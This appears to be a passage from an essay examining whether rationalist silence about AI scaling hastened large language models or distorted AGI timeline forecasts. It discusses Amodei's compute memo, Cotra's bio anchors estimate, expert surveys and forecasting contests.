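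This link is much more direct than any from a forum post, because it involves a person with influence over the budget, a disagreement and a decision. But Amodei persuaded his colleagues from inside the company, so public silence about scaling wouldn't have stopped him. Forum talk could still have contributed indirectly if it had led him and others to work on AI.

henryaj admitted that "the counterfactual is unknown", but doubted that anyone else was pouring millions into training language models or wanted to. That looks too strong. In 2019 Google trained a language model about eight times the size of GPT-2, and Nvidia trained one of 8 billion parameters. Yet both came after GPT-2, and Nvidia based its model heavily on OpenAI's. They show that other companies were willing to follow, which isn't the same as showing that they would have led.

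The closest thing to a reply is an earlier discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum of Matthews's essay, *The AI people have been right a lot*. One participant doubted that the safety movement had changed much, since AI companies had their own reasons to make products reliable and to find out how their models worked. Another thought a stronger criticism was that the movement might have made the AI race start earlier and go faster by getting future leaders obsessed with AGI, helping DeepMind's founders and boosting OpenAI, but hadn't looked into the history closely enough to decide.

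A defender of the movement pointed to better-staffed government safety institutes and independent evaluators such as METR. The defender conceded that some of these would have appeared eventually, but said that getting them sooner was valuable.

Both sides of this argument need to apply the same standard to good and bad effects. If AI safety institutes count as an achievement because they came sooner than they otherwise would have, then bringing large language models forward counts as a harm. A critic who says that companies would have done the safety work anyway should also consider whether they would have scaled up anyway.

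### Comparing the laboratories

Nobody can observe how AI would have developed from 2015 to 2022 without LessWrong, so the next best method is to compare laboratories that had more contact with the rationalists with those that had less.

DeepMind doesn't fit well with the idea that contact with rationalists led AI labs to scaling. Its early funding came partly through Yudkowsky, yet Branwen thought in 2020 that Hassabis still expected to build AGI piece by piece, with inspiration from the brain. OpenAI also had rationalist ties, and it bet on scaling. One difference was that DeepMind could rely on Google for long-term funding. Branwen thought OpenAI had to take a big gamble because it couldn't win by copying DeepMind's approach.

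Companies further from the community give better evidence of whether its public talk mattered. Rethink Priorities counted HyperCLOVA, from South Korea, and Yuan 1.0 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan, from China, among the models similar to GPT-3. All three appeared in 2021, within about 19 months of GPT-3. Their developers probably paid little attention to an English-language forum, and they had OpenAI's paper to work from. If the paper alone was enough for them to build similar models, it was probably enough for Google too.

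This comparison is more informative about who followed OpenAI than about why OpenAI went first. The forum arguments probably didn't have a strong effect on the followers, since they came after the scaling-law paper and the followers could also learn from GPT-3 itself. Talk that helped push OpenAI towards scaling in 2018 or 2019 could have mattered more, because everyone else reacted to what OpenAI did. The best evidence would be dated messages from inside the company showing what Amodei and his colleagues had read and when they became convinced. Without such records, outsiders couldn't distinguish a speed-up of a few weeks from no effect.

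## Did silence leave people wrong about timelines?

Silence about AI capabilities may have left other people planning for the wrong decade, whatever it did to the speed of AI development. To blame silence, we would have to show that these people were mistaken, that somebody withheld information pointing towards the right answer, and that they would have believed it.

Most researchers and forecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress, judging by how their forecasts of nearer events turned out and which way they moved their AGI dates as evidence came in. Nobody can score the forecasts of AGI itself yet, because people don't agree on what would count as its arrival.

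### What was private from 2017 to 2021

The best-known private document from this period is Dario Amodei's memo "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis." He told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that he wrote it in 2017. In the memo, he argued that clever new techniques matter much less than about seven factors: the amount of computation, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, a training objective that keeps working at larger scales, and two technical conditions that keep the calculations stable.

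Amodei's dates aren't quite consistent. He also recalled that the first GPT had just come out when he wrote the memo, which would date it to mid-2018. The memo covered robotics and game-playing systems as well as language models. Even when he saw early scaling results in 2019, he thought the idea had only about a 50% chance of being right. Someone who had read the memo in 2018 would have learned that a senior OpenAI researcher took scaling seriously, and why, but would have had good reason to remain unsure.

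Much of the evidence was already public. Amodei told Patel in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023) that he formed his view between 2014 and 2017, starting with speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu. In December 2017 a Baidu team published *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, which found that errors in speech recognition and several other tasks fell at a regular rate as training data grew. In 2019 the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods that exploit more computation are the most effective in the end.

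In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series Dario Amodei Anthropic*, Amodei said that he and a group at OpenAI were among the first to recognise scaling laws, in 2019 and 2020. Kaplan and colleagues published those laws in January 2020. OpenAI therefore probably had the formulas only months before the public did, though some of its staff had believed the general idea for longer.

Participants in various LessWrong discussions mentioned other things that outsiders didn't know:

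- In 2018, about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked with closely or treated as senior advisers on AI gave a confidential talk. They wanted to take short timelines seriously, but feared that saying so openly would persuade others to get involved in AI without persuading them that it was dangerous.
- In summer 2020, there was gossip that OpenAI planned to scale up by another 100 to 1,000 times.
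- By December 2021, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy had a working model of how AI might speed up its own development. The report based on it appeared about two months after ChatGPT.
- Around the start of 2022, engineers at companies training models with over 10 billion parameters often seemed to expect AGI within 5 to 10 years.

Only the 2018 talk is a clear case of strategic silence. A colleague who helped build Davidson's model said he spent the year before publication adding features, collecting comments and testing the results. The engineers may simply never have written their forecasts down. The participant who reported their views wanted people with very short timelines to post more, because the position got less discussion on LessWrong than the number of people who held it warranted.

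Most of these secrets were dates and plans. By 2020 the main reasons for expecting powerful AI soon were public, but outsiders didn't know how many well-placed people found them convincing.

### Cotra's forecast

Community members outside the private circles relied heavily on Cotra, whose median estimate in 2020 was that transformative AI would arrive by 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) examined why that date now looks too late.

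Cotra had to estimate both how much computation transformative AI would need and how quickly developers would get it. She combined growth in computation with algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let the same computation achieve more, to get growth in "effective" computation. She expected this to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but according to later figures from Epoch AI the factor was about 10.7. She was close on spending and on the price of computation. Her biggest mistake was to put algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, when Epoch's figure was about 200%.

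A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If effective computation must grow by a factor of 10^12 and grows g times a year, the wait in years is

12 / log₁₀(g)

This gives about 22 years when g is 3.6 and about 12 years when g is 10.7. Cotra's model was more complicated, but faster growth alone could explain roughly a decade of her error.

Cotra's main source for algorithmic progress was a public paper by two OpenAI researchers. It found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system had halved every 16 months over seven years, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. Cotra used a lower rate because she thought progress towards transformative AI would be slower. The paper's rate would have cut the wait in the rough calculation from 22 years to 18. Most of the error came from using an easy, well-studied task to predict progress at the frontier, where there was more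 left to improve.

This is where silence could most plausibly have done harm. AI companies could measure how quickly their own methods were improving, and publishing a figure such as "three times a year" would have revealed little to competitors about how to achieve it. But the companies had commercial reasons for secrecy, and nobody has shown that they knew the right figure in 2020. By 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, was arguing that algorithmic progress would be faster than Cotra had assumed, with two more years of data than she had and apparently without needing any secret information.

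Other people reached earlier dates from the same report. Kokotajlo remembered changing each setting he disagreed with in Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky objected that if the method could produce either 2030 or 2050, the forecaster's intuition must come first. Kokotajlo replied that experimenting with the model had changed his intuitions, though he accepted that people often fit models to what they already believe. Either way, the 20-year difference came from people judging public numbers differently.

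In 2022, two years after her original forecast, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI ten years earlier, to about 2040, and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She attributed most of the change to further thinking and conversations rather than to events in the world. This supports the case for open discussion, though it doesn't show that anyone told her something that had been kept secret.

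A reader of the Astral Codex Ten essay suspected that social pressure had shaped Cotra's first forecast. If one setting had produced an alarmingly early date, she might have adjusted others to get a more respectable one. The reader also found it suspicious that she later moved in the same direction as opinion around her. Alexander replied that he doubted this after looking more closely, because she had little choice of data on algorithmic progress and most of her other settings were roughly right. The reader answered that her 2022 revision made several changes, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress, so she could have reached an earlier date the first time.

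### The dispute over Open Philanthropy

In 2025 Yudkowsky asked on LessWrong whether anyone at Open Philanthropy who expected AGI in less than 30 years, or put the risk of ruin above 10%, had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT. He believed that the organisation had promoted long timelines over better ones. He recalled staff telling him in person that the view in Cotra's report would determine MIRI's chances of a grant.

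People familiar with the organisation disagreed. One said that many staff had shorter timelines than Cotra's, and that most of the money for AI safety went to work aimed at scenarios with earlier dates and higher risks. The spending alone is weak evidence of what staff believed, since people can prepare for early dates without thinking them likely. But if many staff did have shorter timelines, outsiders who took the published median as a guide to the organisation's beliefs could have been misled.

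The 2018 talk fits this explanation. The participant who described it thought confidentiality had been a significant part of how Open Philanthropy presented its beliefs. This is one person's memory of an event they couldn't describe in detail, but it is the strongest testimony that some people with short timelines hid them for fear of speeding up AI.

Silence explains Cotra's own median less well, because she was hardly an outsider. Kaplan and colleagues had thanked her for discussing their scaling-law paper or commenting on a draft. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had also named Amodei as one of the three technical advisers its leader had spoken to most about AI. If private access were enough to produce short timelines, Cotra should have been among the first to have them.

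Yudkowsky had no comparable access to OpenAI, yet he told Cotra in 2021 that her timelines were too long. He was probably right about that, but he expected researchers to discover a new approach to AI before the existing one could succeed. As Astral Codex Ten pointed out, researchers had made no such discovery by early 2026, and progress had come mostly from the approach Cotra described.

Yudkowsky's other forecasts have a mixed record. He gave AI at least a 16% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, while Christiano gave it 8%. AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. Neither man had thought this likely, and Christiano, whose time at OpenAI gave him more experience inside an AI company, was further off by a factor of two.

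In 2017 Yudkowsky also bet the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. In December 2022 he wrote that children conceived then might have "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, which one critic took to imply a median forecast of about 2028. In the same post he said that scaling up ChatGPT probably wouldn't produce AGI and that AGI would take surprisingly long. The critic argued that if AI able to destroy humanity arrives after 2037, Yudkowsky's implied forecasts will look worse than Cotra's explicit ones.

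The critic was answering Yudkowsky's claim that his long reply to Cotra amounted to saying that neither of them knew. Yudkowsky's view is defensible, but it makes him hard to use as a test of whether outsiders could do well without private information. Cotra published numbers that others could check and correct, and her critics found the faulty number.

### AI researchers and professional forecasters

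AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has repeatedly asked people who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave even odds by these years:

| Survey | Respondents | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

The respondents' date barely moved over six years that included GPT-2, GPT-3 and the scaling laws. All of these were public, and the respondents were better placed than almost anyone to understand them. The date then moved by 13 years in a single year, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared.

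Some of that jump was a response to information that had been private. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, about when AI Impacts was finishing its 2022 survey, and didn't release it until March 2023. But ChatGPT was closely related to models that researchers could already use, so they could have seen much of what later impressed them.

The answers also depend heavily on the wording. When the 2023 survey asked instead when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. The change in wording moved the date by 69 years, so many respondents probably didn't have settled timelines that secret evidence could have corrected.

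Forecasts of specific results are easier to judge. In summer 2020, *Predictions for GPT-N* examined the scores that OpenAI had published for eight sizes of GPT-3 on 63 tests and variants. It concluded, mostly from inspecting the trends, that about half of the skills tested would probably not improve much with larger models. One of these was choosing sensible endings to short passages, which the HellaSwag test measures. GPT-3 had scored about 79% on HellaSwag, and GPT-4 later scored about 95%. OpenAI hasn't said how much of that gain came from size, but the trend poorly predicted the next model's score.

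The discussion of that post includes a small example of secrecy affecting someone's beliefs. One participant had the impression that people at OpenAI didn't think further scaling was worth the cost. Another replied that, judging by their messages, OpenAI staff seemed to expect more scaling, and passed on gossip about plans to scale up by 100 to 1,000 times. The first participant hadn't heard this and called it helpful. So at least one outsider had underestimated OpenAI's ambitions until someone shared this information.

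In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher and another of Open Philanthropy's named advisers, ran a more formal forecasting contest on the platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four tests, giving a probability distribution for each June from 2022 to 2025. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool. The hardest test, MATH, consisted of problems from mathematics competitions, and the best AI score on it was 6.9% when the contest opened.

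Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that forecasters had expected a score of 12.7% on the MATH benchmark by June 2022, but Google reached 50.3%. They also expected 57.1% on MMLU, a set of school and professional exam questions, and the actual score was about 68%. The forecasters had considered scores that high very unlikely. Progress at understanding video was also somewhat faster than forecast, but progress at resisting deliberately misleading images was slower, so they didn't underestimate progress in every area.

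Luck made the mathematics result look worse. Google published its score on the day the question closed, and the forecasters would have looked much better if it had published a day later. Hypermind also limited how wide some distributions could be. But Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score without that limit. Google's 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast.

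Steinhardt was himself surprised in 2021 that the Hypermind forecasters expected more than 50% by 2025. He thought most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse, though nobody had recorded their predictions. One person had told his group that the test was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he wrote that the experts he had talked to had also underestimated progress, and he had begun entering his own forecasts.

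Secrecy is a weak explanation for the MATH error. The contest stopped taking forecasts nine months before Google announced its result, and Google may not have had the model by then. Forecasters might also have given more weight to a large jump if they had studied public evidence of how quickly scores rise on new tests. One reader pointed out that the best score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction.

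In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which subject experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) tried to persuade one another. According to a participant in the Open Philanthropy dispute, the superforecasters expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that August, and Altman later said it had cost more than $100 million. If he had disclosed the cost then, the forecasts for 2024 and 2030 would have been obviously too low. But Cotra had publicly predicted a $1 billion training run by 2025, and the superforecasters could discuss the subject with experts. Their forecast of only $300 million by 2050 meant rejecting her prediction and the arguments for it.

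The same participant said that Open Philanthropy's advisers had earned unusually large investment returns by betting on faster AI progress than the markets expected. If so, they may have had private information, but they would also have profited by taking public evidence more seriously than most investors did.

### The public

The general public may not have expected AI to come late. In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). The median respondent gave a 54% chance that by 2028 machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human worker. In 2016, AI researchers had given a date more than 30 years later for a similar, somewhat more demanding milestone.

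The public's stated date for AGI was earlier than Cotra's, so it is difficult to argue that rationalists' silence made the public expect AGI too late. The early date probably wasn't foresight, since few respondents had heard of scaling and people who don't know often answer close to 50%.

In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that his biggest surprise of the previous three years was how little the public recognised what was coming. He complained that people were still arguing about the same political issues when AI was close to matching a "country of geniuses in a data center". Amodei's company benefits if people believe him, but he was describing a real puzzle. By then he and other executives were constantly making such predictions, so the public's inattention had little to do with strategic silence.

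Silence could still have affected the public indirectly if it left mostly sceptics to answer journalists' questions. Even people who guessed an early date would then have lacked a serious explanation for it.

### People who had the evidence and doubted it

If silence were the main cause of late timelines, people who had studied the public evidence should have had early ones. A good test case is the blogger nostalgebraist, who had read Branwen's arguments and the papers on GPT-3, and had used ever larger models to run an automated blog with over 80,000 posts.

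In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), nostalgebraist accepted most of the case for scaling. He agreed that larger models would keep getting better at predicting text, that someone would build them, and that a perfect text predictor would have a large share of human abilities. But he doubted that any affordable increase in size would make models noticeably more intelligent. If the abilities that matter appear only with the last tiny reduction in error, reaching them might take far more computation than anyone could buy.

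He also thought people were misreading GPT-3's test results. On most tasks, GPT-3, given a few examples in its instructions, did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had been given extra training on the task. He thought nobody knew whether the tests failed to measure most of what GPT-3 could do or the extra size had added very little. He predicted that larger models would be useful but not "smart" in any way that GPT-3 wasn't.

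That prediction has held up poorly, but the argument for it was careful, and it isn't clear that a secret memo would have changed his mind. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that researchers could predict a model's average error very precisely but not when it would learn arithmetic or programming. He also admitted to a similar mistake of his own. When he first saw GPT-3, he thought it had grasped the essence of language and wondered whether further scaling was the best way forward.

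The evidence that changed nostalgebraist's mind on some points was public. When he posted the draft in November 2021, four months after writing it, he added notes correcting himself. A paper from March had described a better way to measure the knowledge in such models. In May, a large testing project had shown preliminary results in which some abilities appeared suddenly in models of around 100 billion parameters. Both were available before he wrote the draft, but he hadn't read the paper and had missed the project.

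Inattention is a third explanation, alongside silence and disbelief. Even someone who followed the field closely missed two relevant results, and most people follow it much less closely. More open discussion can help, because a reader who missed a paper may hear about it from someone else. When a community discusses results less, people can stay wrong even if no one hides any facts.

Other reactions to GPT-3 suggest disbelief. *The Scaling Hypothesis* says that GPT-3's continued improvement with size surprised most people, including Branwen himself. The overhang post says its author knew of nobody else who had changed careers because of GPT-3, though others in the author's circle could read the same paper and use the same model. Some may have believed the paper but had good reasons not to change jobs, so this is weaker evidence about their timelines than about how urgent they felt the matter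 was.

More recent forecasts offer a cleaner test, because organisations such as METR now publish measurements regularly. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, reports that by early March its author's January forecast of how long a software task AI could complete that year already looked clearly too conservative. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly found in 2026 that experts were still underestimating progress. Companies continue to hide their best models for months, which may explain part of the error. But even with far more public evidence than in 2019, many people still underestimate progress.

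### Forecasts that came too early

Secrecy can make outsiders expect AI too early as well as too late. After GPT-3, one LessWrong user predicted that Google, Nvidia, Amazon or another large company would release a model with over a trillion parameters before the end of 2020 and sell access to it. None did. The overhang post warned that models 100 times larger could arrive within months, and they didn't. Both authors overestimated how quickly companies would act, and better information about company plans might have corrected them.

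Forecasters have also moved their dates later after publishing their reasoning. A member of the AI 2027 team had a median for AGI of 2032 in December 2024, 2031 the following April, and 2033 in July, after the team corrected its model. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had shortened slightly again. These changes are small compared with Cotra's, and they go in both directions, as one would expect from forecasters without a consistent bias.

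We don't yet know whether the engineers with private timelines of 5 to 10 years were right. Their forecasts centred roughly on 2030, so they will have been closer than Cotra's original forecast of 2050 only if AGI arrives before about 2040. People who train large models may also have chosen that work because they already expected it to succeed, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If they had published their forecasts, outsiders would have known what insiders believed, but an outsider who simply adopted those dates might have ended up further from the truth.

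### How to separate silence from disbelief

The most useful evidence would be dated private forecasts from 2017 to 2021. Researchers could compare the forecasts that people at OpenAI, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy wrote to one another with outsiders' forecasts on the same questions at the same time. If the insiders were no more accurate, outsiders lost little by not hearing from them. MIRI's individual estimates would be a good place to start, if anyone kept them. Memories are a poor substitute, because people who now expect AGI soon may wrongly remember having always expected it.

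An experiment could test whether outsiders would have believed the insiders. Suppose forecasters with only public information have a median forecast of 2050, while insiders have a median of 2030. Researchers show half of the outsiders the insiders' evidence and give the other half a similar amount of additional public evidence. If the first group's median moves to 2034 and the second's stays at 2050, withheld information accounts for 16 of the 20 years between outsiders and insiders. If the first group's median moves only to 2046, withheld information accounts for 4 years, and most of the disagreement remains even after outsiders see the insiders' evidence.

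Researchers can no longer run this experiment on people as they were in 2019, but they could run it now with unreleased results from AI companies. They would also need to record what each forecaster had already read. This would distinguish inattentive forecasters, who change their minds when shown a paper that has been public for a year, from those who had already read it and still reject it.

Another test is to look at forecasts when a company reveals something it has known for months. If secrecy had been making forecasts on that subject less accurate, they should change within days. The AI Futures Project, AI Digest and Epoch AI review *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a survey of predictions for a single year. Surveying the same people again just before and after a major disclosure would show how much they learned from it.

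Amodei could also publish his memo, which would let historians compare it with what was public at the time. It is unlikely to help a competitor, because its main ideas are now familiar throughout the industry.
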